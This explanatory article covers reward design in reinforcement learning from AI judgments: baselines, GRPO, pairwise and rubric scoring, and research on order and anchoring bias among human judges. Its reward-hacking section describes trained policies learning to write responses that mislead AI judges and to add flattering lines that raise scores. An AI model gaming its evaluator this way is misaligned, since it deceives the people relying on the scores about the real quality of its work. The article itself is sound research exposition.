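# Relative and absolute scoring in reinforcement learning from AI judgments

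## How an AI judgment changes the model being trained

In reinforcement learning from AI judgments, one AI model assesses the responses of the language model being trained, and a training algorithm makes well-assessed responses more likely and the others less likely. Developers use the method mainly where no program can check the answer, as with essays, advice and open conversation. The judge may score each response separately (absolute scoring) or compare responses with each other (relative scoring). Most current algorithms then add a relative step by measuring each reward against the other rewards for the same prompt.

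### From a prompt to a changed probability

Researchers call the model being trained the policy. For any prompt, the policy defines a probability distribution over possible responses, and the model writes a response by drawing one from that distribution. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, which makes some responses more likely and others less likely rather than correcting any particular text.

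A training step starts with a prompt, such as a request for a letter of condolence. The model being trained, called the policy, writes a group of responses to it, often eight or sixteen. Another model, the AI judge, then assesses them. Its output may be a number, a verdict that one letter is better than another, or a page of criticism that ends with a verdict. A rule converts this output into a numerical reward for each response. The training algorithm then subtracts a baseline, the level of reward that counts as ordinary for the prompt, from each reward. The difference is called the advantage. A positive advantage makes the response more likely and a negative one makes it less likely, with a stronger effect the further the advantage is from zero.

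Suppose the judge scores four letters 6, 7, 7 and 8 on a scale from 0 to 9, and the algorithm uses their mean, 7, as the baseline. The advantages are −1, 0, 0 and +1. The training step makes the last letter more likely and the first less likely, and does not directly change the probability of the middle two. If the judge were two points stricter with all four letters, the advantages would be the same. But if it were two points too strict with only the best letter, the scores would be 6, 7, 7 and 6, and the mean would fall to 6.5. The step would then make the two middle letters more likely and the best one less likely.

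In the common setup, every token (a word or piece of a word) in a response receives the same advantage. If a letter has nine good sentences and one false one, training raises or lowers the probability of all ten together.

### The policy-gradient rule and the baseline

The rule that links advantage to probability goes back to REINFORCE, an algorithm that Ronald Williams published in 1992. Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic*, write it with a baseline as follows:

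∇J(θ) = E[ (R(x, y) − b(x)) · ∇ log π(y | x) ]

Here x is the prompt, y a response, θ the parameters of the policy, and π(y | x) the probability that the policy gives to y. J is the policy's average reward, which training is meant to increase. The term ∇ log π(y | x) is the direction in parameter space in which the log-probability of y rises fastest. R is the reward and b the baseline, so the bracket is the advantage. E is the average over prompts and the policy's own responses. Algorithms cannot compute this average exactly, so they sample some responses and average over those.

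Subtracting a baseline leaves the average update unchanged. For a fixed prompt, the baseline contributes b(x) times the average of ∇ log π(y | x), and that average is zero:

Σ π(y | x) · ∇ log π(y | x) = Σ ∇π(y | x) = ∇ Σ π(y | x) = ∇1 = 0

The sums run over all possible responses. The first step holds because the gradient of a quantity's logarithm is the quantity's gradient divided by the quantity itself. The last two hold because the probabilities always add up to 1, and a constant has no gradient. The argument works for any value of b(x), as long as the baseline does not depend on the response whose update it enters, though it may depend on the prompt. If it did depend on that response, b could not be moved outside the sum, and the update might be biased. Both Choi and colleagues and Zeng, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Shrinking the Variance*, state this condition.

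The baseline reduces the noise in the updates without changing their average. For example, suppose a policy has only two possible responses, A and B, each with probability one half and with rewards of 8 and 6. A single parameter controls the balance, and increasing it raises the log-probability of A at a rate of ½ and lowers that of B at the same rate. Without a baseline, drawing A pushes the parameter by 8 × ½ = 4, and drawing B pushes it by 6 × (−½) = −3. The average push is 0.5, which is in the right direction, but each individual push is far from that average. With a baseline of 7, drawing A gives 1 × ½ = 0.5 and drawing B gives (−1) × (−½) = 0.5, so the average is the same and the noise is gone. This happens because the part of the reward that all responses share no longer multiplies a randomly sampled direction. In a real model, the same effect reduces the noise but does not eliminate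 it.

The usual baseline is the current policy's average reward for the prompt. Zeng and colleagues point out that this does not quite minimize noise, because the optimal baseline also depends on how strongly each response moves the parameters, but the average is much easier to estimate. An older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization, trains a second network to estimate it, which Choi and colleagues say roughly doubles the resources needed. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), now widely used, subtracts the group's mean reward and, in its standard form, also divides by the group's standard deviation. Strictly, a group mean breaks the independence condition because it includes the reward of the response being scored. If the algorithm only subtracts the mean, the effect is mild. In a group of eight, the average update shrinks by one eighth and keeps its direction. A variant called RLOO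 avoids the problem by averaging over only the other responses.

With a fixed number of responses per training step, sampling more responses per prompt means using fewer prompts. Choi and colleagues compared one response from each of many prompts with eight responses from each of an eighth as many, holding the quality of the baseline equal. Using eight responses per prompt gave noisier updates, and the gap was wider when the prompts came from several domains. Groups therefore stay small (Zeng and colleagues put the usual limit at 16 even in industrial training), and the mean of so few rewards is an uncertain baseline. Both papers study tasks with checkable answers, where the reward is reliable. With an AI judge, errors in the scores also enter the baseline.

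### Where scores, comparisons and normalization enter

In absolute scoring, also called pointwise scoring, the judge sees one response and rates it against a scale or a rubric (a list of criteria). In pairwise comparison, the judge sees two responses and picks the better one. Within-group normalization happens after the judgments have been turned into rewards. It subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and usually divides the result by the group's standard deviation. A training run can therefore combine it with either kind of judging, and most do.

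*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a run that combines absolute scores with normalization. The judge rates each response from 0 to 9. The reward is the average of all ten possible ratings, weighted by the probability that the judge assigns to each, which allows finer distinctions than whole numbers. The policy writes eight responses per prompt, and GRPO normalizes their rewards, so the update depends only on how the responses differ, even though the judge never compares them. Liu and colleagues mainly used absolute scores because comparing responses within a group takes much more computation.

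Comparisons must be converted into a score for each response before GRPO can use them. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes how NVIDIA did this for the language model of the same name, which generated 16 responses per prompt during training. Comparing every pair would take 120 comparisons, so the developers arranged the responses in a ring and compared each with the next, which takes 16. The judge read each pair in both orders and gave each response a helpfulness score from 1 to 5. It also gave a verdict on the pair, which was used to break ties. A response's basic reward was the average of its scores from its two matches. The scheme mixes absolute and relative scoring, because the judge scored each response individually but saw it alongside another. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reports that a later NVIDIA model went back to comparing all pairs.

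Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RRC*, discard the scores and reward each response in proportion to the number of rivals it beats in its group. *MatrixReward* (2026) compares several such combinations on one open-ended training task: a single overall score per response passed to GRPO, a win rate (the share of its comparisons that a response wins) over every pair in the group, and a scheme that normalizes each quality dimension separately before adding the results. Normalizing first puts the dimensions on an equal scale, so the one with the widest spread of scores doesn't dominate the advantage, as it can when the dimensions are added first.

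### AI judges in training since 2022

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), a paper by the AI company Anthropic, introduced the term "RL from AI Feedback". The policy wrote two responses to a prompt designed to elicit harmful content, and a language model chose the better one according to a principle from a short written list, the constitution. These choices, mixed with human judgments of helpfulness, trained a preference model, which assigns a score to any single response. That score served as the reward, so the method turned comparisons into absolute scores. This step usually relies on the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that one response beats another depends only on the difference between their scores.

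It was unclear whether AI labels could replace human ones until Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google compared the two directly in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023). Human evaluators preferred summaries from the policy trained on AI feedback to those from the model before reinforcement learning 71% of the time, compared with 73% for the policy trained on human feedback. For helpful dialogue, the figures were 63% and 64%. Neither difference was statistically significant. AI feedback did better on harmlessness, with evaluators rating 88% of responses harmless, compared with 76% for human feedback.

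Lee and colleagues also tried leaving out the preference model and having the judge rate each response from 1 to 10 during training. Evaluators preferred the resulting summaries 60% of the time to those from a policy whose preference model had learned from comparisons by a judge of the same size. This is only weak evidence that absolute scoring is better, because removing the preference model could also explain the result. A preference model learns from responses that the policy wrote before training, and it becomes less reliable as the policy's responses become less like them. A judge that scores directly does not have to learn from such a sample.

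By 2026 AI judges had become a regular part of training for open-ended tasks, often with a rubric. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) gives the usual formula. The judge decides whether the response meets each criterion, and the reward is the total weight of the criteria met divided by the total of all positive weights. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the Chinese developer DeepSeek replaced conventional preference models, for tasks that are hard to check, with a judge that reasons in text and evaluates responses using rubrics. The policy itself acts as the judge, so training improves its ability to respond and its ability to judge together. At Meta, Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) used comparison instead. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, they first train a judge that reasons before it answers, then reward the policy based on the judge's comparisons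 among several responses. They use the same recipe for mathematics and instruction-following.

### Reward hacking and the questions for every scheme

Reward hacking occurs when the model being trained raises its reward by exploiting the judge's errors instead of improving its responses. Typically, the reward keeps rising while a better judge's assessment of the same responses falls.

Liu and colleagues produced this pattern under controlled conditions. They treated one strong model as the standard of quality, trained smaller judges to imitate it, and trained policies on the smaller judges' scores. When the judges scored without reasoning first, the policies' scores from the training judge rose during training while their scores from the strong model fell. Policies trained with judges that reasoned first also received high scores from the strong model, but they had partly learned to write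 responses that mislead AI judges in general. A high score from a second AI judge therefore does not prove that the responses are good.

For any scheme in this field, one can ask which information about quality the training signal keeps, which of the judge's errors it includes, and what the policy gains by exploiting those errors.

Wang and colleagues say that a reward should preserve both order and margin, so that a better response always has a higher reward and a large difference in quality gives a large difference in reward. Even a reward with both properties leaves much out. Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026) object in *LLM-as-a-Coach* that a single number discards the judge's written criticism and can give the same score to responses with different strengths. For example, under a rubric with weights of 3, 2 and 1, a response that meets only the first criterion and one that meets only the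 other two both earn 3 out of 6.

Which errors enter training depends on what the judge sees and what the algorithm subtracts afterwards. A judge's general strictness cancels out when the algorithm subtracts the group mean, as it did with the four letters. When a judge compares responses, it can favor whichever comes first or second, an error that cannot occur when it scores a single response alone. Lee and colleagues found this bias especially in smaller judges and averaged over both orders to reduce it. Some errors remain under any of these methods because they are part of how the judge defines quality. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, treats AI feedback as a stand-in for human preferences and examines how its bias affects what the policy learns.

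The gain from exploiting a judge's error also depends on the scoring scheme, and it can change during training. Suppose a flattering first line adds one point to any condolence letter's score. If one letter in a group of four has the line, the group mean rises by a quarter of a point and that letter's advantage rises by three quarters. Once all four letters have it, the mean has risen by a full point and the line gives no advantage. But a letter without it would lose three quarters of a point of advantage, so training does not push the policy to drop the line.

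## Order and anchoring effects in human judging

An absolute score is a sound training signal only if it depends on the response and not on what the judge assessed before it. Research on human judges gives reason to doubt that a fixed scale ensures this. Judges in gymnastics, diving and figure skating mark each performance individually against published rules, yet in many competitions their marks vary with the order of the performers. In a serial position effect, the score depends on where an item comes in the sequence, as when scores generally rise from the first performer to the last. In a sequential effect, the score depends on the item just before. Psychologists call this assimilation if the score moves towards the previous one, and contrast if it moves away.

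### Later performers in song contests and figure skating

In *Save the last dance for me* (2005), Bruine de Bruin found that ratings rose with order of appearance in both the Eurovision Song Contest and the World and European figure skating championships. Before 1975, Eurovision judges gave all their scores at the end of the contest, but the organizers later had them score each song right after hearing it (Marris, *Compete last, finish first*, 2005). Ratings rose under both procedures, which suggests that late acts did not do better only because judges remembered them more clearly. Bruine de Bruin suggested that judges form an impression of each act as it appears, even when they do not have to give a score until the end.

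Skating competitions have at least two rounds. Organizers draw lots for the starting order of the first, and in the second the skaters with better first-round scores perform later. Higher scores for later skaters in the second round are therefore weak evidence of bias, because those skaters are better on average. The first-round order provides stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on ability. In a follow-up with a larger dataset, Bruine de Bruin found that skaters who drew a late start in the first round received better scores in that round and the next.

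A lucky draw can affect the second round in two obvious ways. A higher first-round score gives the skater a later start, which may help again, or the judges may let the first-round result influence them. Courty's *Are judges influenced by past outcomes?* found evidence of influence from earlier results with a regression discontinuity design, which compares cases just above a cutoff with cases just below it. Suppose the rules put the best six skaters of the first round into the last starting group. The sixth and seventh may differ by a fraction of a point, so their ability should be almost the same, but the judges see only the sixth among the leaders. If second-round scores jump at the cutoff, ability is an unlikely reason, though part of the jump in this example could be a serial position effect, because the sixth skater also starts later. Courty concluded that judges systematically rely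 on earlier scores despite explicit instructions not to, and that this distorts the rankings most when the signal about the first round is coarse.

Later contestants also generally receive higher scores in other contests that draw the order of performance at random. *Order effects in the results of song contests* (Antipov and Pokryshevskaya, 2017) cites earlier research that found this in Eurovision and the Queen Elisabeth music competition. A random draw gives everyone the same chance of a late slot, but the contestants who get one still have an advantage.

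Sometimes judges favor the first entry rather than the last. *Serial position bias among experts* (Reimão, Sabbadini and Rego, 2025) studied *The Great British Bake Off*, a television contest in which expert judges taste dishes without knowing who made them and then rank them. The judges favored the first dish they tasted, both in the British program and in other English-language versions, and the study found no advantage for the last.

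Bruine de Bruin's tentative explanation for the rise in skating scores is compatible with such differences. She suggested that judges look at what distinguishes each performer from the previous ones. When the standard is high, those features are mostly good, so each new performer seems a little better than the last. Dan Ariely, a decision scientist whom Marris interviewed, pointed out that scores could just as well fall in a contest where faults stand out more than merits.

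### Team order in gymnastics

In team gymnastics, coaches usually put their weakest gymnast first and their best last, partly because they expect later performers to receive better scores. Slate (2012) reported that the coach Bela Karolyi gave this reason when he called it a mistake for Team USA to have Jordyn Wieber compete first at the 2012 Olympics. Because coaches order their gymnasts this way, a rise in scores during a competition may reflect better gymnasts, more generous judges or both.

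John Scheer, a gymnastics judge and education researcher at the University of Nebraska-Lincoln, used videotape to separate the two. According to Sports Illustrated's *A Gymnastics Critic Says the Later You Perform, the Better You Score* (1984), his interest began at a high school meet in Nebraska in 1971, when several coaches told him that the marks kept rising. He dismissed the idea, then checked the scores and found that marks had risen in all seven events, and that the rise was statistically significant in three.

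Scheer filmed a college meet in 1973 and made two versions of the tape, one in the original order and one with the first and fourth gymnasts of selected teams swapped. Twelve nationally certified judges scored one version and, 48 hours later, the other. They gave the same routine significantly higher marks when the gymnast appeared fourth on the team rather than first. Scheer and his colleague Charles Ansorge repeated the experiment with tapes from a women's regional championship in 1977. Ten judges scored 40 gymnasts in both the first and fifth positions on their teams, and again gave higher marks in the later position.

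Scheer's explanation was that judges expect the best gymnasts at the end and see what they expect. *Expectation biases in gymnastics judging* (Plessner, 1999) examined how this expectation affects scores by showing 48 gymnastics judges a videotaped men's team competition with the target routines in either the first or the fifth position. Routines in the fifth position scored higher, but the effect depended on how difficult the routine was to judge. Plessner traced it partly to shortcuts in forming the final score and partly to how judges registered single elements. Bias in registering elements enters before the judge chooses a number, so a stricter rule for turning observed faults into deductions would not remove it.

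### Elite gymnastics with a random starting order

Some elite competitions draw lots for the starting order, so researchers can look for order effects without using videotaped performances. Rotthoff (2015), in *(Not Finding a) Sequential Order Bias in Elite Level Gymnastics*, found that scores rose over the course of the 2009 World Championships but found no such effect at the 2013 championships. Rotthoff (2020), in *Revisiting difficulty bias, and other forms of bias, in elite level gymnastics*, first found an advantage for later gymnasts, but it disappeared when he accounted for the difficulty of their routines.

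Joustra, Koning and Krumer (2020), in *Order Effects in Elite Gymnastics*, argue that Rotthoff's data are not ideal because they come from qualifying rounds, where coaches may have some say in the order and gymnasts who are sure to qualify may hold back. They instead used 1,434 routines from apparatus finals at 18 major tournaments between 2009 and 2017. These finals usually have eight gymnasts, and lots determine their order. As a check, they compared the order in each final with the qualification ranking and found an average correlation of zero.

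The measure was the execution score, which starts at 10 and falls with each fault. A separate panel scores difficulty. Women's execution scores rose by 0.044 standard deviations with each later position, or 0.01 to 0.03 points. From first to eighth, the total rise was 0.07 to 0.21 points. The average gap in total score between gold and bronze on the women's floor exercise was 0.35 points under the latest rules in the data. For men, the estimated rise was 0.006 standard deviations per position, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

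Joustra and colleagues offer two explanations for the difference. The first is that judges are biased and the women's rules leave them more room for subjective judgment. Women can lose up to one point on the beam and up to two on the floor for a lack of artistry, and no criterion in the men's rules is as subjective. The second is that gymnasts who perform late know what score they have to beat, and this knowledge may help women and men differently.

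Later work supports the result for men more than the one for women. Chen, Chen and Lu (2026), in *Start order and medal outcomes*, analyzed men's apparatus finals at three Olympic Games and nine World Championships and found no significant correlation between starting order and final rank on any apparatus. Gymnasts in the second half of the order did better only on the pommel horse, and one such exception among six apparatuses is not very surprising. For women, Helder's (2023) bachelor's thesis, *Imperfections in a sport striving for perfection?*, found no overall order effect in randomized finals. Helder measured how much each gymnast improved or declined between qualification and final. This removes lasting differences in ability but adds the random variation in the qualifying routine to that in the final, which makes a small effect harder to detect.

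### The influence of the previous performance

A gymnast's score could also depend on who performed just before. Damisch, Mussweiler and Plessner (2006), in *Olympic medals as fruits of comparison?*, found assimilation in scores from the 2004 Olympic Games, meaning that a gymnast who followed a high score tended to receive a high score too. The partial correlation between neighboring scores, which measures how closely they go together once order of appearance is taken into account, was 0.31, according to Zhao, Andersson and colleagues (2017) in *Sequential Effects in Essay Ratings*.

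Controlling for position was necessary because the order in 2004 was not random. If better gymnasts tend to perform later, a strong gymnast usually follows another strong gymnast, and neighbors' scores are correlated even if every judge is fair. This control removes the effect of a steady rise in ability, but neighbors may also be similar in ability for other reasons.

The correlation disappears when the starting order is random. Rotthoff found no influence from the preceding gymnast in either the 2009 or the 2013 data. In the finals that Joustra and colleagues studied, when the preceding gymnast scored one standard deviation higher, the next gymnast's score was lower by 0.02 standard deviations for women and 0.01 for men, each with a standard error of about 0.04. An effect close to the size of the one in the 2004 data would lie far outside that margin. Much of the Olympic correlation therefore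 probably came from the starting order, although judging rules also changed after 2004.

Kramer (2017), in *Sequential effects in Olympic synchronized diving scores*, expected assimilation and found the opposite. He collected 3,872 scores from the synchronized diving finals of 2012 and 2016. In each final, eight pairs dive in a random order that stays the same for all five or six rounds, and 11 judges score every dive without consulting each other. Across all rounds, each judge's successive scores were positively correlated, but this was misleading. Divers attempt harder dives in later rounds and make more mistakes, so scores fell as the final went on, and successive scores tended to be similar because they mostly came from the same round.

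Kramer analyzed each round separately and found negative correlations of −0.19 to −0.36 in six of the eight events, and none in the other two, both women's events in 2016. Kramer concluded that a pair loses points by diving after a strong pair and gains points by diving after a weak one.

The evidence for contrast is weaker than these figures suggest, because a random order produces a correlation of about −1/7, or −0.14, even with perfectly consistent judges. If one of eight dives scores d points above the round's average, the other seven, including the dive that follows, must average d/7 points below it. The six negative results are more negative than −0.14 by between 0.05 and 0.22, while the two results of zero are above it and would, if anything, point to assimilation. The order is also fixed, so if the draw happens to alternate strong and weak pairs, the correlation will be negative in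 every round and for every judge. The data therefore contain eight random orders, not hundreds of independent tests.

The largest body of evidence comes from Zhao and colleagues, who analyzed 146,727 scores that 88 raters gave to 67,500 English essays in a Chinese university entrance exam in 2011. A computer distributed the essays at random, so consecutive essays would not be expected to be alike. For each score, the researchers calculated how many of the rater's nine previous scores had been high, and they controlled for the student's results in other parts of the test. They found assimilation, meaning that scores were drawn toward the previous ones, and more experienced raters were less susceptible to it. The same pattern could also arise if a rater became more lenient for an hour and gave high scores to ten essays in a row, without any score influencing the next.

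Earlier laboratory experiments with essays mostly found contrast effects. Zhao and colleagues describe one in which college students gave the same mediocre essays higher marks after poor essays than after good ones. The students were untrained and marked only a few texts, whereas professional raters mark long series and may judge almost automatically.

### Similarity testing and anchoring

Damisch and colleagues explain the two directions by proposing that a judge first forms a rough impression of whether the current performance resembles the previous one. On this account, the judge then notices further similarities if the two seem alike, which moves the scores together (assimilation), or further differences if they don't, which moves the scores apart (contrast). They tested this in the laboratory by changing how similar two gymnasts appeared, for example by giving them the same or different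 nationalities. Apparent similarity produced assimilation, and apparent difference produced contrast.

The account is harder to test outside the laboratory because either result can be explained afterwards. Kramer predicted assimilation in synchronized diving partly because the divers are so alike. When he found contrast, he suggested that judges of synchronization look for differences between the two divers in a pair, and then do the same when comparing pairs. Both arguments are reasonable, so the theory gives a firm prediction only where researchers measure or control perceived similarity separately.

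A previously seen number can also pull a later numerical judgment toward it, even when there are no performances to compare. This effect is called anchoring. In an experiment described in 1974, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants, having rigged it to stop at 10 or 65. The participants said whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was higher or lower than that number, and then estimated the percentage. Although the number was obviously irrelevant, the median estimate was 25% after the wheel stopped at 10 and 45% after it stopped at 65.

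*Connecting the dots* (Imhoff and Barker, 2023) describes two theories of how anchoring works. Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people start from the anchor and adjust until they reach a plausible value. Someone who thinks that a protest drew between 2,000 and 5,000 people will stop near 5,000 when starting from a high number and near 2,000 when starting from a low one. Under the newer scale distortion theory, the anchor changes what the numbers seem to mean but not the person's impression of the crowd. To someone who has just heard that a counter-protest drew 150,000 people, 4,000 sounds tiny, so they give a larger number to describe the same crowd.

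Imhoff and Barker also separated the influence of a previous item from that of a previous answer. Their participants repeatedly estimated how many dots a picture contained. Each estimate shifted away from the number of dots in the previous picture and towards the participant's own previous estimate, and the two effects added up.

Pictures of dots are far simpler than gymnastics routines, but the same two effects could occur in sports judging. A strong routine might make the next one look worse, while its high score pulls the next score upwards. A correlation between neighboring scores measures only their combined effect. Different sports could therefore show opposite results because the balance between the two effects differs, and a correlation of zero could mean that they cancel out. Other people's scores can also influence judges. Helder cites a 1983 experiment in which Scheer and colleagues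 posted falsified scores and found that these affected the judges' scoring.

### The calibration account

*Serial-Position Effects in Evaluative Judgments* (Unkelbach and Memmert, 2014) attributes serial position effects to what judges expect to come later. Judges have to translate performances into the available marks, but at the beginning of a series they don't yet know how good or bad the performances will be. An extreme mark is risky at that point. If a professor gives the first student an A and the next student is much better, the second can only receive an A too. A middle grade leaves room to mark later students higher or lower. Judges who want to be consistent therefore avoid extreme marks until they have calibrated their scale to the performances.

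Under calibration, an early start hurts a good performer but helps a bad one, whereas a general rise in generosity would put both at a disadvantage. Unkelbach and Memmert report experiments in which students and professors graded filmed oral exams, with the same exam placed either first or fifth of six. Good exams received an A in 11.5% of cases in the fifth position and never in the first. Poor exams received an F in 30.6% of cases in the fifth position and 22.4% in the first. In a contest where nearly everyone is good, the same tendency would look like an advantage for all late performers.

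In another test, soccer referees watched ten fouls that experts had chosen because each had about an even chance of deserving a yellow card, the formal warning for a serious offense. Referees who saw the fouls in the order of a match gave a card in 36.4% of cases, compared with 47.3% for those who judged each scene on its own, in random order.

These results do not show whether the judges were looking ahead or comparing each item with earlier ones. In *Extreme judgments depend on the expectation of following judgments*, Fasold, Memmert and Unkelbach (2012) therefore had participants judge a single gymnastics performance. They told 21 participants that it would be the only one and 20 that a series would follow. Everyone saw the same performance and could call it bad, average or good. Among those who expected no further performances, 57% called it bad or good rather than average, compared with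 25% of those who expected a series.

Because nobody had judged anything beforehand, no previous performance or score can explain the difference. But the percentages come from small groups, 12 of 21 people and 5 of 20, so a few different answers would have changed them considerably. The experiment supports the idea that expectation alone can make judges cautious, but gives only a rough estimate of how much.

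It may also be reasonable for judges to score early performers cautiously. Rotthoff points out that if the order is random, the first of n performers has only a 1/n chance of being the best. If the maximum score is 10, a judge who awards it early cannot give a higher score to a better performance later. Holding back the top marks preserves the ranking but makes the early scores too low as measures of quality.

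If calibration fully explained the effect, judges should be able to avoid it by waiting to score until they have seen everyone. Unkelbach and Memmert report preliminary evidence that this works for oral exams. But in Eurovision before 1975, late acts had an advantage even though judges announced their scores at the end. Unkelbach and Memmert acknowledge that judges may form scores in their heads during the series and then fail to revise them enough.

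### Range-frequency theory

In 1965, the psychologist Allen Parducci proposed a formula for how the other items in a set affect the judgment of one of them. His range-frequency theory combines an item's place between the lowest and highest values with its rank:

J = w · R + (1 − w) · F

R = (S − S_min) / (S_max − S_min)

F = (rank − 1) / (N − 1)

J is the judgment on a scale from 0 to 1, S is the judge's impression of the item, and S_min and S_max are the lowest and highest impressions in the set. N is the number of items, and the lowest item has rank 1. The weight w, between 0 and 1, determines how much the range counts compared with the rank.

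In the set 2, 3, 4 and 10, the value 4 is two units above the minimum in a range of eight, so R = 2/8 = 0.25. Two of the other three values are below it, so F = 2/3 ≈ 0.67. With equal weights, J = 0.5 × 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.67 ≈ 0.46.

If the 10 becomes a 5, the 4 keeps its rank, but R rises to 2/3 and the judgment to 0.67. On a scale from 0 to 9, its score would rise from about 4 to 6 because another item became weaker. If instead the 3 becomes a 6, the range stays the same, but the 4 drops to second from the bottom, so F falls to 0.33 and the judgment to 0.29. A score on a fixed scale can look absolute and still depend on the set of items the judge has in mind.

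At the beginning of a series, a judge lacks the formula's S_min and S_max. *A theory-based intervention to prevent calibration effects in serial sport performance evaluations* (Fasold, Memmert and Unkelbach, 2015) tested whether supplying them would help. Handball coaches graded 20 filmed performances by young players in random order. Half the coaches first saw the two best and two worst performances from an earlier test.

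In the dribbling test, coaches without this preview gave the best or worst possible grade in 1.3% of their first ten judgments and 5.3% of the next ten, compared with 7.3% and 6.0% for coaches with it. In the gymnastics test, the figures were 3.8% and 6.9% without the preview and 11.5% and 10.8% with it. Extreme grades were rare in every group (only 2 of 150 early judgments in the dribbling test without a preview), so the exact percentages are uncertain. But the preview raised the share of extreme grades in both tests, as expected under the calibration account.

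### Figure skating's move from placements to points

The rule that combines the scores can also make order matter, even if the judges are consistent. Until 2004, skating judges gave marks up to 6.0, but these served only to rank the skaters. Officials combined the judges' rankings into a placement for each part of the competition. At the 2002 Winter Olympics, they multiplied each woman's short program placement by 0.5, added her free skate placement, and gave the gold medal to the woman with the lowest total.

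Michelle Kwan had placed first in the short program there, and Sarah Hughes fourth. With only Irina Slutskaya left to skate, Hughes was first in the free skate and Kwan second. Kwan's total was 0.5 + 2 = 2.5 and Hughes's was 2 + 1 = 3, so Kwan was ahead. Slutskaya then placed second in the free skate, which moved Kwan down to third and raised Kwan's total to 3.5. Hughes was now ahead of Kwan, although neither had skated again and no judge had changed either skater's marks. Slutskaya's total was also 3, but Hughes won the gold medal because the free skate decided ties.

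The International Skating Union, the sport's governing body, adopted a points system in 2004. Each jump, spin or other element has a base value, which judges raise or lower according to how well the skater performs it. They also mark the program as a whole. Each skater's points add up to a total, so a later skater can no longer reverse the order of two earlier ones.

The new rule does not prevent a judge's standard from shifting during the event, but it does reduce one reason for holding back high marks early on. Under the old system, a judge who gave the first skater a nearly perfect mark had little room to rank later skaters above her. The championships in Bruine de Bruin's first paper used the old system, so part of the rise she found may reflect judges keeping room for better skaters.

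### What applies to a judge without memory

Only the part of these effects that arises in the judge is relevant to AI judges, and not every research design isolates it. Studies that use a random draw for starting order measure the total benefit of starting late, including any effect on the performers. Showing judges videotaped performances in a changed order holds the performances constant, but the judges know that no medals depend on their marks. A regression discontinuity design uses real championships, but its result applies only to skaters near the cutoff. Correlations between neighboring scores are the hardest to interpret, because differences in ability, a gradual change in strictness or small group size can all produce them.

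An AI judge that scores each response in a separate call receives neither the earlier responses nor their scores, provided the developer does not carry the conversation over between calls. It therefore cannot show a serial position effect across calls, and the previous response cannot pull its score up or down. It also does not have to keep its scores consistent with later ones. It may still avoid extreme scores, for instance because of the ratings in its training data, but it will then do so at every point in the sequence.

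Effects that depend on the content of a single prompt could still occur. An example score in the instructions could act as an anchor, and when one prompt contains several responses, their order could affect the scores. If the prompt names the author of a response, the name could create an expectation, as a gymnast's place in the team did for Plessner's judges.

The lack of memory also has a drawback, because a judge that sees one response at a time cannot learn the range of quality from the others. Unkelbach and Memmert discuss an alternative to their own account, called decision by sampling, in which people judge an item by its rank among the examples that come to mind. At the start of a match, a referee can compare the first foul only with fouls remembered from a whole career, including some terrible ones, so a serious foul seems less serious. An AI judge without memory is always in that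 referee's position. If it works similarly, which experiments on people cannot establish, it would give middling scores to responses that a judge that saw the whole group could easily tell apart.

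## Absolute scores from an AI judge

*On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (Lail and Markham, 2026) includes a typical template for absolute scoring, with instructions for the judge to consider qualities such as accuracy, relevance and depth, write a short explanation and end with a number from 1 to 10. Other templates describe what each score means. A program reads the number and often rescales it to between 0 and 1.

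### Sampled scores and probability-weighted means

A judge's score is sampled at random, just as the policy's responses are. If a judge gives the score 8 a probability of 60% and the score 7 a probability of 40%, the same response may get 8 on one call and 7 on the next. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) had 12 judge models score responses to 5,000 prompts ten times each. The most stable judges gave a response its most frequent score in 70% to 80% of runs, and the least stable did so in 40% to 50%.

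Developers can avoid the draw with the probability-weighted mean that Liu, Yu and colleagues used as a reward:

S = Σ k · p(k)

Here k runs over the possible scores and p(k) is the probability of each. The response above gets 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 7 = 7.6. Suppose a slightly better response has a 70% chance of an 8 and a 30% chance of a 7. Its weighted mean is 7.7, so it always scores higher. With one sampled score each, the better response would score higher 28% of the time, lower 18% of the time, and the same 54% of the time.

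In tests by Girrbach and colleagues, weighted means identified the preferred of two responses up to 5 percentage points more often than sampled ten-point scores. Weighted means worked less well when the judge's probabilities were poorly calibrated, and failed completely with Prometheus, a model trained for judging, which did not follow the new prompt. The method also requires access to the judge's token probabilities, which some providers do not offer. If the judge reasons before scoring, some randomness returns, because the probabilities depend on the reasoning it samples.

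The benefit for training is less certain. Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, trained a small model with GRPO on medical questions, using two judges and leaving out responses on which the judges strongly disagreed. Replacing whole-number scores with weighted means raised the policy's result on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, from 0.295 to 0.364. But the new reward also gave more weight to whichever judge was more confident, so the weighted means may not account for the whole gain. The confidence intervals reflect only the choice of test questions, not variation between training runs.

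### Checklist rubrics

A checklist rubric replaces one overall judgment with several specific ones. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), a language model writes 7 to 20 criteria for each prompt and labels them essential, important, optional or pitfalls. The judge can read the whole list and return a single number, or it can judge each criterion separately and a program adds up the results.

Formulas for the sum treat faults differently. The usual one gives a fault a negative weight and divides the total by the sum of the positive weights. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a response instead earns points for each fault it avoids:

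R = ( Σ₊ w · g + Σ₋ |w| · (1 − g) ) / Σ |w|

The weight of a criterion is w, and g is 1 if the judge finds that the criterion applies to the response and 0 if not. The first sum covers the positive weights and the second the negative ones.

For example, take two merits with weights 3 and 2 and a fault with weight −1. A response with the first merit and the fault earns (3 − 1)/5 = 0.4 under the usual formula and 3/6 = 0.5 under the other. Without the fault, it would earn 0.6 and 0.67 respectively. The rewards differ, but for any one prompt each is a linear function of the other. Standard GRPO normalization removes such differences, so both formulas produce the same advantages.

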